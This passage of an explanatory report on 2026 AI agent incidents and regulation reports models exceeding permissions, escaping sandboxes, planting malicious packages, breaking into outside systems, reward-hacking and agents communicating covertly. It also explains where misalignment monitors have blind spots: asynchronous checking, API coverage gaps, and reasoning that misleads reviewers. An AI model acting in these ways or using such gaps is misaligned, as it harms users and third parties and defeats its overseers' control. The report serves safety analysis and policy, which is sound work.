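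Astra's rate of 0.063% would mean about 630 serious flags in a million such tasks. The rate for customers could be higher or lower, since OpenAI's staff use Codex differently. The simulation also covers only one turn per task, so it would miss behaviour that gradually becomes less careful over a long run. Serious flags fell overall, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, a behaviour that played a large part in the Hugging Face incident.

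Long runs can also lead an agent to exceed its permission without meeting a barrier. In the chained-task tests, dots did so about twice as often with ten intervening tasks as with five. A test built around planted flags would miss this, because the dot isn't trying to get around a barrier. OpenAI also gave dots misleading hints that encouraged unjustified actions, and none of the 151 tasks went wrong. By the rule of three, this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

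Anthropic's tests show a similar improvement between models, but with higher failure rates. Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag incidents in a simulation where the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside company's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape 59% of the time, Opus 5 tried 15% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never tried. Because models from the same company differ this much, a buyer can't judge an agent's restraint by who made it.

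These figures don't show that Claude is less safe than Astra, because an automated auditor was actively trying to make the Claude models misbehave, whereas OpenAI's scenarios were mostly fixed. Anthropic also simulated a simplified Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This is good evidence for OpenAI's explanation that rewarding small cheats in training can lead to much worse behaviour.

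### How misalignment monitoring works

Because Astra still oversteps sometimes, OpenAI added a monitor that watches for it. The misuse monitors look for users who want dangerous help, whereas this one looks for an agent that is acting against its user's wishes. It works as follows:

1. It reads the agent's chain of thought and actions, along with everything that goes into and comes out of the conversation.
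2. It looks for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission or deleting something that the user wanted to keep.
3. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the session automatically.
4. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to resume. The monitor keeps running if they do.

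Users can't resume some sessions, including those that the monitor stops through the API. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

The monitor runs alongside the agent, which doesn't wait to be checked before it acts. Suppose an agent can't book a hall with its user's account and uses a colleague's saved login instead. The monitor may detect this in the agent's reasoning and pause the session, but by then the agent may already have made the booking. The monitor is therefore better at interrupting a long series of harmful actions than at preventing a single quick one, such as an email to the wrong person. Auto-review does check commands before they run, but only those that leave the sandbox. Checking every step in advance would presumably make agents much slower.

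The monitor's coverage also depends on how a customer connects to Astra. OpenAI doesn't use it in the Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In the newer Responses API, some requests aren't linked by a lasting record. The monitor still reads these requests and can send alerts, but it can't combine them into one history or pause the session. A harmful plan spread over many such requests would be harder to recognise.

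OpenAI introduced this monitoring with Astra. For the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it lists the safeguards of the older GPT-5.6 models, so Sol and Luna may not have the same protection, even though Sol did worse than Astra at respecting warnings.

OpenAI estimates that its current internal monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage internal systems, a specialised monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions detected nearly every attempt, but the production system sometimes didn't assign the top priority needed to page the security team. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

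Anthropic found that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. One of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about half. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. So it seems sensible to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

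Anthropic's auto mode, which checks actions before they happen, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because those actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. Newer monitors that Anthropic built to detect sandbox escapes reliably caught this behaviour.

### Safeguards before a model reaches customers

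None of the incidents described in detail involved a product on sale, so customer safeguards alone would not have prevented them. OpenAI has since tightened the rules for its own research. It runs high-risk code on isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, so a flaw in one shared service should no longer open a route to the internet. It also encrypts checkpoints (saved copies) of Astra-based models and limits who can access them. Encryption makes a stolen copy much harder to use, though it doesn't make the model behave better.

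A new Astra model must pass an alignment test before OpenAI's staff can use it as a coding agent, and OpenAI restricts access to it at first. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, including training and testing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

This last rule may matter more than any new detector, because in June a detector worked and people investigated, but they let the test continue. Under the new rule, those who want to continue a test must justify doing so. The rule still depends on someone responding, so OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody does.

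Anthropic has made similar changes. Its monitors now halt a training or test run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It is adding impossible tasks and runs of thousands of steps to its alignment tests, because its earlier tests hadn't prepared it for these incidents.

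### How far test awareness weakens the good results

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this awareness in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

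Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's recreated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might have stopped if they had thought the victims were real, in which case their failure rates overstate the danger. AISI has the same doubt about its results for Astra. But Mythos 5 used the same justification while attacking real systems, so developers can't dismiss a bad result just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

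Some of OpenAI's evidence suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. In the planted-flag test, Sol's reasoning discussed how OpenAI had built the trap, but Sol often attacked anyway. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether its task was deliberately impossible.

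These checks detect a model's awareness of being tested only if the model writes it down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does. The evidence that Astra improves on Sol is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Astra will never attack an off-limits system. Monitoring real sessions can help show whether it would, because there is no test for the model to recognise, although it might still behave better if it knows that someone is watching.

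## Outside checks on developers' classifications and safeguards

OpenAI wrote the definitions of High and Critical, ran most of the tests on Astra, rated the model and approved its release. Outsiders have gained some influence over such decisions since 2025. California and the European Union have laws in force, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and government institutes and private firms test many models before release. But none of these laws defines High or Critical models. They mostly require developers to have some system for assessing severe risks and to report how they use it.

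### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards those thresholds trigger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

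When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It must also state how much outside evaluators took part, but the law sets no minimum, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that no outsiders tested the model. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

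California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A company can be penalized for, among other things, failing to comply with its own framework, which makes its promises legal duties. OpenAI's partial halt of work on Astra in August 2026 could in principle raise the question of whether it complied. A court would first have to decide whether the halt rule belongs to the framework that the law requires, since OpenAI has also published a separate governance framework for legal purposes. Penalizing such failures may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

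The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the text of California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and help pay for the office that oversees them. That office can add reporting requirements without a new law. New York's governor is also considering a requirement for emergency shut-off mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

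| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Does it reach the agent product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Mainly the model |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Mainly the model |
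| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The model, with lighter duties for most products |

### Incidents too small for the state laws

Both state laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An agent could cause such an incident through an unsupervised cyberattack or by evading its developer's control. But forwarding a guest list to a stranger or emptying one bank account falls far below that threshold, and far below those in the developers' own frameworks. Other laws, such as those on privacy or fraud, may still apply.

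The duty to publish a report depends on the model too. ChatGPT agent included a new model, so its launch would probably have required a report if SB 53 had been in force. Dots run on Astra, an existing model, and putting it into a new harness doesn't clearly count as a substantial modification. OpenAI published safety tests for dots anyway, but a less careful company might not.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds. The California Legislature limited it to four cases:

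- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the last case could cover it, and lawyers could argue about whether agents that used a software store to exchange messages and to get out had "deceived" OpenAI. Anthropic's four incidents fit even less well, since the company found no attempt at concealment. The laws could therefore leave out the near misses from which a regulator might learn the most.

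### The European Union can restrict a model

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists duties to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The public sees less of this information than it does in California. Providers must publish a summary of the training content, but much of the other documentation goes to authorities or to companies that build on the model.

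The Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers may use other adequate methods. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

EU law seems to have affected what developers assess. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the risks providers must address include harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the governance framework it wrote for California and the EU a year later has risk tiers for manipulation.

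The Commission can act against the model itself, which is the main difference from the American laws. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. It can also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases and is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German news site Heise. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, is adding 38 people to monitor companies and can interview their staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Thirty-eight people is a small team for checking several developers that each release new models every few months.

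The AI Office also oversees products built by the company that made the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. So if OpenAI offers dots in the EU, the office will supervise them as well as Astra. For now, the product rules require little of an ordinary agent beyond telling people they are dealing with AI. Stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, don't apply until December 2027, and an agent that books venues probably won't count as high-risk. None of these rules specifies when an agent must ask before paying a deposit.

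The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending developers questions in late August about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's break-ins, and that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

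It isn't settled whether the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing, and legal experts interviewed for Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) doubted the reach of the EU's powers. The rules focus on models placed on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was released by OpenAI that same month. California's law is clearer because it explicitly requires developers to assess the risks of internal use.

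### Federal proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't itself repeal those laws, but SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

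In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill under discussion. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. That standard would protect companies from arbitrary bans, but most of the ratings described so far would not meet it, because being unable to rule out a capability does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

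The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had supported California's law, and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the company had also supported a stricter one in Illinois. Anthropic called the override's wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. The prospects for a stronger bill may therefore have improved.

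### What outside testers can see, publish and block

The two main government testers are the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. They can see a great deal when a developer cooperates. For example, OpenAI gave AISI access to its internal policies and the monitors' reasoning.

The developer still decides what to share and when, and OpenAI reports no government test of Astra's jailbreak defences. AISI also can't stop a release by finding a problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected that further testing would find more universal jailbreaks.

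The US government can also block a model through export controls, as it did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. These controls work quickly, but they are a crude response to a weak classifier because they also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong.

Private evaluators depend even more on the developer. SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research get early access only when a company grants it, so they have some reason to soften their criticism if they want to be invited back. That doesn't mean they hide bad results. SecureBio publishes its own reports, and Irregular's finding that Astra never beat a fully hardened target is in tension with OpenAI's Critical rating. Yet much of what the public knows about such tests comes from the system card, where the developer decides how much detail to include.

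New York is setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so the centre may end up testing only models that any customer can buy. The EU's planned test environments could be more useful, because the Commission can also demand information and restrict a model if the results are bad.

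### Praise for precaution and doubts about security

Self-classification can lead to a cautious decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Teran praised OpenAI for treating the agent as High without definitive evidence. Teran also commended the detailed system card and the outside red teaming. The praise is deserved because none of the laws above obliged OpenAI to choose that rating in July 2025.

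A cautious rating protects people only if the safeguards it triggers work. Teran left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect a determined attacker. AISI's later success against GPT-5.6 suggests that these were the right questions.

AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined the same release and was less impressed by the security side. A High rating requires OpenAI to prevent misuse and to protect the model's weights from theft. The system card's only paragraph on security, which the blog called vacuous, didn't make clear whether OpenAI was claiming to meet its High standard. The blog added that the standard is so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

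OpenAI has a good reason to be brief about how it guards its weights, since a detailed account would help a thief. For the same reason, SB 53 lets a developer redact details that would endanger its security, provided that it explains the redaction where it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. An outside auditor could still check what is withheld from the public, just as an auditor can inspect a bank's vault without the bank publishing its plans.

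Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes it the first state to require yearly independent audits of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond relying only on developers' own reports. Most of the law's duties, including the audits, begin in January 2028, a long wait given how quickly OpenAI's cyber rating rose to Critical.

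TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to developers that grade themselves. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts its weights and limits who can copy them. But if the company promises in its framework only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the auditor has no fixed standard for judging whether those measures are enough. Audits will be more useful if developers first make more specific promises.

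### Rewriting a promise when it becomes costly

Critics see Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally as proof that companies abandon voluntary frameworks when they become inconvenient. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change as part of their case. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

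Anthropic defends continuing to build by arguing that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Soares reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Supporting a joint pause while refusing to stop alone is consistent, but it also suits Anthropic, which can keep building while it waits for an agreement that may never come.

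Much of the disagreement is about what a promise to pause would have achieved. If rivals are only a few months behind, one company's pause delays a dangerous ability by a few months at most. But the critics are right on the narrower point that the old promise gave outsiders something fairly definite to hold Anthropic to, while the condition that replaced it depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

The statement is less convincing as a judgment of one company, because OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause about rivals. Voluntary rules sometimes constrain developers, as OpenAI's August pause showed, although the company alone decided how much work had to stop.

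The new laws in California and New York let a developer loosen its framework, but they require it to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the company can start following the weaker rule before it publishes the justification. The requirement makes it harder to loosen a framework unnoticed, but it doesn't stop a company that is willing to accept the criticism.

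In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, European campaigners argued that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as test results and the amount of computing used. They also urged the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

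### The Paris Call

A common limit on risk would remove some of the pressure to weaken a framework, because no developer would fall behind competitors by respecting it. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they agreed on no deadlines and no level of risk that all of them would treat as unacceptable, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

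Even if the companies were willing, they would find it difficult to write a shared limit because they define their thresholds so differently. They would have to agree on what to measure before setting the limit.

The shared alerts could be useful sooner. A working alert system might have helped OpenAI link its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in earlier. But the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although both companies have had similar incidents.
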